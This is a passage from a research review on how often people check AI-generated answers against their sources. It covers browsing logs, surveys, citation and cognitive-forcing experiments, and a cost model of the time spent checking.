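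This result is discouraging for evidence appraisal because a polished summary of the Drug X evidence would be an artifact. Anthropic suggests that people may think finished-looking work needs less scrutiny, that they may want artifacts for tasks where factual accuracy matters less, or that they may test artifacts outside the chat. Its data can't distinguish these explanations. Like Biswas and Lin, Anthropic observed only what users typed, so it couldn't detect a user who compared Claude's summary with the trial report without mentioning it.

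### Logged clicks and hovers

The largest record of how often users open sources comes from ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% produced an AI summary.

| What users did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
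|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew repeated each search in April to see whether it produced a summary and recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it would have missed clicks on any later source. The summaries may also have changed since the original searches in March.

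The difference between the two columns is harder to interpret because Google does not choose at random which searches get an AI summary. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced one, compared with 53% of those of ten words or more. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg can stop once they see the answer. People asking long questions might therefore have clicked less even without a summary. Pew's data show that clicks were less common on pages with a summary, but not how much of the difference the summaries caused.

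Most people who search Google are also not trying to verify anything. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, studied people who had more reason to check. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The software logged when students moved the mouse over a reference, which often displays a preview, and when they clicked on one. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

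Twelve students are too few to support a ranking of nine systems, and the systems date from July 2025. The low rates are still notable because the students' task was to judge whether the answers were accurate. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania suspect that the students relied on whether an answer sounded plausible. This may be reasonable for a question in the study about why leaves change colour in autumn, because many students know roughly what the answer is. It would work less well for Drug X, because it is plausible that a drug that lowers blood pressure prevents strokes.

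Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people hovered over citations, a lighter form of inspection than opening the source. Their 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice, and some received answers with numbered citations. Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.77%. The researchers call this checking a citation, but hovering displayed only the source's web address.

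### What people say they do

Surveys produce higher figures. A UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers found that 26% of users click on the sources chatbots provide to verify the information, according to The Brussels Times, which cites Press Gazette. The figure was 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. Publishers lose visitors when people read an AI answer instead of the article behind it, so the association has an interest in showing that AI reduces clicks. The figures may be accurate, but an independent survey would be a useful check.

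*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of chatbot layouts, cites a larger survey in 45 markets that also found low click-through rates. In that survey, 4% of respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, so the comparison is fair only if the 4% is a share of chatbot users rather than of everyone surveyed.

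Other surveys cover verification more broadly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot had provided, and seeing what other people had written about the subject.

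*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two surveys with seemingly lower rates of checking than the 94.7% who verify sometimes. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. These figures can be compatible, because someone who checks one answer in fifty verifies sometimes but not regularly.

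People may also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. None of these surveys compared respondents' answers with their browsing records, so they can't show whether this happened. Surveys are more useful for learning when people think checking is worthwhile. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 58.5% of respondents said they double-checked information to make sure it was accurate for their own use, 52.2% before passing it on, and about 39% because the subject was important or high-stakes.

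### Citations, labels and trust

Citations can affect people who never open them. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive answers with zero, one or five citations and asked them to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but their trust did not differ significantly between one citation and five.

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions. The random citations still raised trust compared with no citations, though less than relevant ones did. But when participants had hovered over the random citations to inspect them, the answers had an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Irrelevant citations may therefore make an answer more convincing only when users don't inspect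 them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The comparison between zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, but they came from about 300 people who each gave around ten, so small differences look more certain than they are. Random citations reduced trust overall, which is odd because they looked the same as relevant ones until someone hovered over them, and people rarely did. Part of the difference may have come from who was in each group rather than from the citations.

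Participants who inspected citations tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who already distrusted an answer were more likely to inspect its citations, but seeing the addresses could also have lowered their trust. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it assigned citations at random but let participants choose whether to inspect them.

Recognising a cited source can also reassure people. In the UK publishers' survey, 90% of users said they would believe a chatbot that cited a source they recognised as trustworthy, compared with 25% for a source that was neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy and 10% for an untrustworthy one. About a third said they would go no further if they considered the source either highly trustworthy or highly untrustworthy. This does little harm if they distrust the source and discard the claim, but it is riskier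 if they trust the source, because even a reputable source may not support the claim.

Warren and colleagues tested source and confidence labels in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

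The screenshots had one of five kinds of indicator or none. Some had source icons, some had a high or low confidence rating, and some combined source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted it slightly more with source icons or a simple confidence label than with a percentage. The differences were 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and trust ratings often did not differ from those for screenshots without an indicator.

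A small effect may still matter here, because people were poor at recognising errors. On average, those who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, so the chatbot's stated confidence changed their judgements about as much as its correctness did.

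Once Warren and colleagues told participants which answers were correct, the differences between the indicators disappeared and participants' responses depended almost entirely on correctness. This is reassuring only if people find out when an answer is wrong. Outside an experiment, a patient who reads the wrong dose of labetalol would have to discover the error by consulting another source. The experiment can't show whether a source icon makes that more likely, because the icons were part of a picture and participants couldn't click on them.

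### Health decisions and following links

Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, studied how people used several layouts of a system that answers medical questions. Few people followed the links to verify the answers, whichever layout they had, but those who did made better health-related decisions.

Following links may improve decisions, but the people who followed them chose to do so, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affect decisions. They may have known more about health, taken more time or been more careful. A careful person might follow a link and make a good decision even if the linked page didn't help. Someone with medical knowledge might follow a link because the answer looked odd, and might have decided well without it.

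The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to assign people at random to read the source or not, then compare their decisions. Comparing layouts could also have helped if Gayen and colleagues had assigned them at random and one had led many more people to follow links. Better decisions among everyone shown that layout would then have been some evidence that the links helped. But no layout led many more people to follow links, so the comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't remains open to other explanations.

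### Comparing the measures

The figures range from 1% to 94.7%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Type of evidence | What counted | Result | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Browsing logs | Visits with a click on a link in the summary | 1% | 15% of visits without a summary had a click on a search result |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Logged in a study | Clicks on references | About 12% at most | None |
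| Ding and colleagues | Logged in a study | Answers with a citation that someone hovered over | 9.77% | None |
| Biswas and Lin | Chat records | Replies that questioned the answer | 28.7% | None |
| UK publishers' survey | Self-report | Users who click on chatbot sources | 26% | 41% for plain search |
| 45-market survey | Self-report | Respondents who always or often click through | 4% | 19% for search engines |
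| Warren and colleagues | Self-report | Users who verify some of the time | 94.7% | None |

The rate at which users check sources differs greatly depending on whether researchers count people or answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants inspected the citations of fewer than 10% of the answers, but 42.1% of the participants who received citations inspected at least one. Similarly, the 26% of users in the publishers' survey and the 1% of visits in Pew's logs could both be accurate, because someone who clicks on one source a month could report clicking on sources while ignoring nearly all of them.

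Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. People in the publishers' survey answered about chatbots, Google's AI mode and plain search, so the order of the three figures is more reliable than their exact values. Across studies, the logs show at most that people leave the sources of most AI answers unopened. Pew's users and Ouyang and Narechania's students had different reasons for reading the answers, but both groups rarely clicked on the sources.

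Three of the studies include a comparison without AI, and in all three, people opened fewer pages from AI answers. None of the three randomly assigned people to an AI answer or a plain search for the same question. Pew's comparison involves different searches, and the other two rely on what people remember or choose to report.

People also click for different reasons in each setting. In a plain search, they usually have to open a page to get the information, so most of those clicks are for reading rather than checking. When an assistant has already given the answer, opening the source is mostly useful for learning more or verifying the answer. Someone who now reads a summary instead of opening the Drug X report loses a chance to notice that the investigators did not measure strokes, though they might have read only the abstract and missed it anyway. A fair baseline would therefore have to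 record both whether people opened the document and whether they compared the claim with it.

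## What checking costs and how many errors it catches

Checking an AI answer against its source takes time, and if the answer is right, the reader gains only reassurance. Leaving most sources unopened may be careless or a sensible use of time, depending on how often the answers are wrong, how long an error takes to find, and how much damage an undetected error does.

### Overreliance as a choice

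Many researchers attribute overreliance to biases in how people think. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is largely a choice. Consciously or not, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it.

In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In the first study, some answers came with an explanation and some did not. In easy mazes, the explanation made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In hard mazes, people accepted wrong answers less often when they had an explanation, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. They also accepted wrong answers less often when the researchers made the explanations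 easier to understand or paid more for correct answers.

Most earlier experiments had found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people estimated the calories in food from a photograph. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients, but people would still have had to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

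In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let someone verify the answer. They collected 29 results from earlier experiments to see whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made the answer verifiable. In 21 of the other 24 it did not, and in the remaining three it did better even without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and only five cases had explanations they judged to make the answer verifiable.

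A reader can quickly check a claim about what a report says if the assistant quotes the relevant passage. For example, if an assistant claims that the Drug X investigators measured blood pressure at 12 weeks and quotes the sentence, the reader can find it in the report within seconds. Claims about what is missing are harder to verify. No single quotation can prove that the investigators did not count strokes, so the reader has to look everywhere the report might mention strokes.

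### A formula for checking time

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, turns the trade-off into formulas. They come from search theory, which here treats the error as the target of the reader's search. The preprint contains no new data on people, so the formulas are predictions about how people check.

If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reader finds it within V minutes is:

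1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average number of minutes a reader takes to find an existing error (it is unrelated to the kappa that measures agreement). With κ = 5, the reader has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each further five minutes, the reader catches on average 63% of the remaining errors, and so finds fewer each time.

In Lijo's example, a reader who finds an error spends 10 minutes repairing it. A missed error takes up 600 minutes later, often of somebody else's time, so catching one saves 590 minutes. For Drug X, the 600 minutes could be spent withdrawing and correcting a patient leaflet.

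Suppose one draft in ten contains an error. At the start, each minute of checking saves about 0.1 × 590/5 = 11.8 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, because the reader will probably have found any error by then. After about 12 minutes, another minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the reader should stop.

By the same reasoning, checking is worth starting only if the first minute saves at least a minute. This requires an error rate above κ/(c − R), where c is the number of minutes a missed error takes up later and R is the number of minutes needed to repair an error. Here the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate/threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm.

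The table applies the formulas to an error rate of 10%. The last column adds up checking, repairs and later damage.

| Minutes of checking | Chance of finding an error | Errors left in 1,000 drafts | Expected cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 60.0 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 85 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 63% | 37 | 27.7 |
| 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 98% | 2 | 22.1 |

The second row describes a reader who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when the real rate is 10%. The reader checks each draft for 50 seconds, which would be the right amount if the rate were 1%. At the real rate, errors escape in about 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The reader spends 12 minutes less on checking each draft, but with the time needed to deal with missed errors, each draft takes about 33 minutes more on average.

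The opposite mistake is less harmful. A reader who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per draft. Given this difference, someone who is unsure how accurate a language model is should lean towards suspicion.

A more accurate language model does not at first reduce the errors that get past a well-informed reader, because the reader spends less time checking. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best checking time drops from about 12 minutes to about 9, and errors still escape in 0.85% of drafts. Escaped errors become rarer only when the model's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the reader stops checking.

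Making errors easier to find saves the reader time and improves the work straight away. If links to the relevant passages cut κ from 5 minutes to 1, the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls to about 4 minutes, and escaped errors fall to 0.17% of drafts. Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument that being able to verify an answer matters more than the AI's accuracy.

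Readers can't know that a language model's error rate is below the threshold unless someone has checked its work. By Lijo's calculation, a checker would have to review 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%.

### The assumptions behind the formulas

The exact figures depend on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
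- The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
- A repaired draft has no errors left.
- The reader chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected cost, including costs that fall on other people, given what the reader believes about the error rate.
- The reader sets the checking time in advance and reads on after finding an error.

Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. With other detection curves, the logarithmic rule fails, but overestimating the language model's accuracy still never leads a reader to check more or let fewer errors through. If the reader stops at the first error, the escape rate is no longer constant, but it changes little. At a 10% error rate, it is 0.77% instead of 0.85%.

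The most doubtful assumption for evidence appraisal is that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. A reader who doesn't know that blood pressure is a surrogate could compare the Drug X claim with the report for hours and see nothing wrong. Errors also vary in how long they take to find. A wrong number of participants might take a minute, while an unmentioned exclusion could take much longer. The formulas also leave out false alarms, in which a reader wrongly changes something that was right.

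Readers probably also ignore time that other people would lose. Suppose the person checking would lose only 60 of the 600 minutes. Their own threshold would be 5/50, or 10%, so at an error rate of 10% they would gain nothing by checking, even if they knew the rate exactly. The low click rates in the previous section may therefore reflect how little readers have to lose, and don't prove that they trust AI answers too much.

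Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked financial figures in short briefs. Its instructions stated the costs of looking up a figure and of missing an error, and how often the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the model looked up figures in all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error it looked at, so it missed errors because it didn't look up the figures, not because it couldn't correct them. But the model was told the costs and error rate, which people usually have to guess.

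### What two clinicians corrected

*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people caught when they had to check every output of TRoB-1, a small model trained to apply Cochrane's earlier risk-of-bias tool.

For each domain, a clinician picked out the relevant passage of the trial report. TRoB-1 returned a rating, an exact quotation from the passage and a short explanation. The clinician then kept or changed the rating. Two clinicians worked separately through the same 161 ratings from 24 trials. Two experienced reviewers set the reference standard by consensus, and a senior expert settled unresolved cases.

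| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors before checking | 42 | 43 |
| Errors corrected | 13 (31%) | 18 (42%) |
| Errors that escaped | 29 | 25 |
| Correct ratings made wrong | 0 of 119 | 0 of 118 |
| Accuracy after checking | 82.0% | 84.5% |

The two clinicians had chosen different passages, so the model made slightly different errors for each. Checking raised accuracy by 8 points for one and 11 for the other, but most of the model's errors went undetected both times.

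The clinicians caught all three of the most dangerous errors, in which the model rated a high-risk item as low-risk. The first clinician faced one of these and the second faced two. They did worse when the correct rating was "unclear", which applies when a report leaves out details that a reviewer needs. Both ended up rating some of these items as low-risk. Li and colleagues suggest that incomplete trial reports may be the reason. It may also be harder to notice a missing detail than a flaw that is plainly described.

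The first clinician spent 330 minutes choosing passages and then 52 minutes checking the ratings, or about 20 seconds per rating. If detection followed Lijo's formula, the clinician would have caught about two-thirds of the errors, instead of 31%, by spending a minute on each rating. This estimate is probably too high, because looking at the right quotation for longer does not help someone who misunderstands the tool.

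The study had no group of clinicians working without the model, so it cannot show whether clinicians are more or less accurate with TRoB-1 than alone. It also cannot show how many of the errors the clinicians missed were due to the model's influence. The model's explanation may have persuaded a clinician to keep a wrong rating, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but the clinician might also have made the same mistake unaided.

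The time saved is uncertain for the same reason. The experienced reviewers took about 40 and 45 minutes per trial, whereas the clinicians took about 19 and 20, including the model's running time. But the reviewers were different people, and their job was to produce the reference standard. They could also consult protocols and registries, while the clinicians gave the model only selected passages.

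The lack of spoiled ratings is good news, because errors introduced by checkers could cancel out the benefit of checking. But only two people took part, and checkers who seldom change a rating have few chances to spoil one.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people with and without AI on seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

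In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked, and 121 had no chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

People consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Since they often didn't consult it, they followed its answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where its answer was wrong.

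Some of the people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer had probably already thought of it. It was the wrong answer that most tempts people, and participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though participants often ignored the chatbot.

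Access to the chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence to 77%, compared with 65% in the other group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

The effort of checking can't fully explain these results. Anyone can test "10 cents" in a few seconds by adding 10 cents to $1.10. A reader who doesn't suspect that an answer is wrong won't do even that, which fits the belief part of Lijo's formulas.

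In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. Even with payment and feedback, participants followed the wrong answers more often than they rejected them. The payment made errors more expensive, and the feedback could reveal that the chatbot was unreliable. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

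In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall but had little effect on how often they followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit).

People who reject a chatbot's wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

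These puzzles differ greatly from evidence appraisal because participants had no source to consult and could check an answer only by reasoning. Someone with the Drug X report has a better way to catch an error, but also has more to read.

### Speed and accuracy together

Lijo also reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled such problems badly. The experiment included a group without AI, so it shows how much accuracy the consultants lost by using AI as well as how much time they saved.

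| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 |

The group given an overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes per task and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes, which Lijo calls the break-even cost. If correcting a wrong answer takes longer than that, using the AI on this task wastes time overall. For the group without the overview, the figure is about 49 minutes.

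The consultants may have overestimated GPT-4, or they may have judged it correctly and checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo points out that the published data fit both explanations.

In a study by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo summarises, physicians with AI help took about two minutes longer per case than those without it and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning.

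### AI-assisted data extraction

Data extraction should be one of the easier tasks to check, because a program can show the passage each value came from. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes TrialMind, a system that lets users click on an extracted value to see its source text.

In a pilot of TrialMind, two participants each received ten clinical studies. They extracted data from five by hand, and for the other five they checked and corrected a first version that TrialMind had produced. With TrialMind, accuracy was 23.5% higher on average and the work took 63.4% less time.

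That is a large gain in speed and accuracy, but with two people and so few studies, easier papers in one half could explain some of it. The gap was smallest for details of study design, which people can often find in the abstract, and larger for participants and results, which tend to appear deeper in the paper. This fits the maze studies, where the AI's explanations helped most when the task was hard to do alone.

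Wang and colleagues also found that TrialMind on its own was least accurate for results. In immunotherapy studies, it got 95% of the study-design items right but only 42% of the results. A person checking its work should therefore spend most of their time on the results and little on the design. In Lijo's formulas, these are two different error rates that call for different checking times.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports that, in a similar arrangement, the AI took 26.6 seconds per study. With human review, the whole process took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. Nearly all of those 14 minutes were human time, so a faster AI would barely shorten the process.

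Lijo shows that this limit applies generally, because a task can never take less time than people spend giving instructions, waiting and checking. In a benchmark of professional tasks that Lijo examines, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Even a perfect, instantaneous AI could make that work only about 3.7 times faster, unless the experts also reviewed faster.

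The custom ChatGPT's entries agreed with human extraction about 90% of the time, so about one item in ten differed and needed a careful check. The easiest way to review faster is to check less carefully, so the 22 minutes are a real saving only if the reviewers checked those items properly.

### Mandatory checkpoints

Designers can try to prevent careless acceptance by making people approve each step. Islam, Sami and colleagues did this in CoSLR, a system that uses language models to help researchers write literature reviews (*Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026). The researcher must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report.

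Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes. In a survey afterwards, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two people answered 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would accept the system's output unchecked.

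That conclusion goes a little further than the survey answers do, because someone can trust a summary and still check it. Nobody in the study completed a full review, so the survey can't show how participants would behave if their own names were on the paper. They also had very little time to discover the system's mistakes. Participants who described themselves as researchers did not differ detectably from the rest.

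The concern is still reasonable, because a checkpoint can make people click "approve" without making them read. In Lijo's formulas, a checkpoint guarantees a chance to check but doesn't change the loss from a missed error, the reader's belief about the error rate, or κ. A reader who would otherwise have spent no time checking still has no reason to spend any. Some participants asked for clearer checkpoints and for better links between the report and the papers behind it. Better links seem more promising because they would make errors quicker to find.

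### Why the catch rates differ

The clinicians and the puzzle-solvers caught broadly similar shares of the AI's errors, but in very different circumstances.

| Study | Who checked | What counted as a catch | Share of errors caught | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two clinicians | Changing a wrong rating to the correct one | 31% and 42% | Not measured |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | People who consulted the chatbot | Not following its wrong answer | 20.2% | 45.8% of puzzles correct |
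| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no payment or feedback | People who consulted the chatbot | Not following its wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.4% of puzzles correct |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, payment and feedback | People who consulted the chatbot | Not following its wrong answer | 42.3% | 64.2% of puzzles correct |

The clinicians were told to check every output against the source and take responsibility for the final rating, and they had the relevant passage in front of them. They probably missed errors even when they checked, because a risk-of-bias rating requires judgement and two trained people can read the same sentence and disagree. The puzzles have one right answer that anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic, but nobody had told the participants to check and many had no reason to think they should, so they probably missed errors because they weren't looking for them.

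More time or a stronger warning might have helped the puzzle-solvers, as payment and feedback apparently did. But the clinicians might have gained more from better training in the tool, or from seeing the whole report instead of a passage.

How well people do a task without AI also affects how many of its errors they catch. Payment and feedback raised participants' accuracy by about 22 percentage points on puzzles they solved without a chatbot. Some of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers therefore came from solving the puzzles better, not only from trusting the chatbot less. An expert who already knows what the Drug X investigators measured will catch the error about strokes without being especially vigilant.

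A catch rate also depends on which errors the AI makes. If a better model stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so people could catch a smaller share of them and still produce better work. The first clinician caught 13 of 42 errors and left 29. If a better model had made only ten errors and the clinician had caught none, the catch rate would have been zero, but only ten errors would have remained.

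## Whether AI-generated questions lead users back to the source

Readers rarely look for errors they don't suspect. A critical question from a model might prompt them to check by suggesting that something could be wrong and where to look. Researchers have tested several versions of this idea, and some helped people reason better or reject more wrong answers. But the studies mostly measured judgements, ratings or searches, so it is unclear whether a model's questions lead readers to open a primary source.

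### Four responses to one question

Suppose the assistant follows its sentence about Drug X with a question: "Were people over 65 included?"

The reader can open the trial report, find the age range, 40 to 65, and learn from the people who ran the trial that the answer is no. The list of outcomes is probably nearby, so the reader may also notice that the investigators measured blood pressure and not strokes.

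The reader can instead ask the model the question. It may correctly answer that the trial enrolled adults aged 40 to 65, but the reader then has two statements from the model and hasn't checked either against the report.

A reader could also answer from memory. They might wrongly assume that a trial would include older people because high blood pressure is common in old age, and then feel that they had dealt with the question. Finally, the reader could ignore the question, which at least gives no false impression of having checked.

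Readers check the source only if they open the report, though asking a model can still produce a correct answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately. However, ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong, and a reader with the Drug X sentence is in that position.

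### How a question could help or harm

In principle, a question can help by showing readers which part of the source to check. A reader asked "Were people over 65 included?" can go to the enrolment criteria, which take perhaps a minute to find, whereas "Is this claim reliable?" doesn't indicate where to look. A question can also raise doubt, so a reader who assumed that the assistant is almost always right may decide to check this answer.

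AI-generated questions risk making an answer look already examined. Three sharp questions under a paragraph resemble a careful reviewer's work, and a hurried reader may assume that someone has answered them. Citations seemed to reassure people in a similar way in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

A question can make readers suspicious of a correct answer as easily as a wrong one, and the time they spend doubting a correct answer is wasted. Because questions can both help and hinder, their overall effect depends on what readers do in response.

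### Explanations framed as questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements about socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Participants received an AI explanation of the reasoning, similar information phrased as a question, or no feedback. They recognised flawed statements best when they got questions.

For Drug X, an explanation might read, "This does not follow, because a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing strokes." The question version might be, "If a drug lowers blood pressure, does it follow that it prevents strokes?" Readers of the question have to decide for themselves whether the conclusion follows, which may be why the questions worked better.

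The AI in this experiment was always correct, so its questions drew attention to real flaws. Models that write their own critical questions often miss the important weakness. The task also required no outside information, because readers could judge the logic of each statement from the statement alone. A reader could recognize that the Drug X argument is invalid without knowing what the investigators measured.

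*AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, MIT Media Lab's project page on the work with 210 participants, also reports that the questions increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources. This is encouraging, but wanting to verify something takes no effort, and surveys already suggest far more checking than browsing records do.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, cites this experiment to support putting questions beside AI output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

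### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons for them. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and gave bad advice.

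Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. These three cognitive forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
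| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, the share of people who removed the right ingredient fell from 49% without AI to 8% with immediate advice. Cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss. People still did better on those meals without AI, although they did better with it across all the meals.

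Forcing did not improve overall accuracy across the meals. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. A critical question could also lead people to reject good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasise a trade-off in which people like the most effective designs least, but their average ratings suggest that it is modest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for immediate advice), but did not find the task any harder, and the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is the correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

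The benefit may also depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among people who enjoy it, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps the first group is mixed.

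Participants in this experiment had no source to open and could notice the AI's mistake from the photograph alone. Someone who stares at the Drug X sentence for 30 seconds may become suspicious of it but will learn nothing about the trial. The pause is useful for evidence appraisal only if the reader then looks at the trial report.

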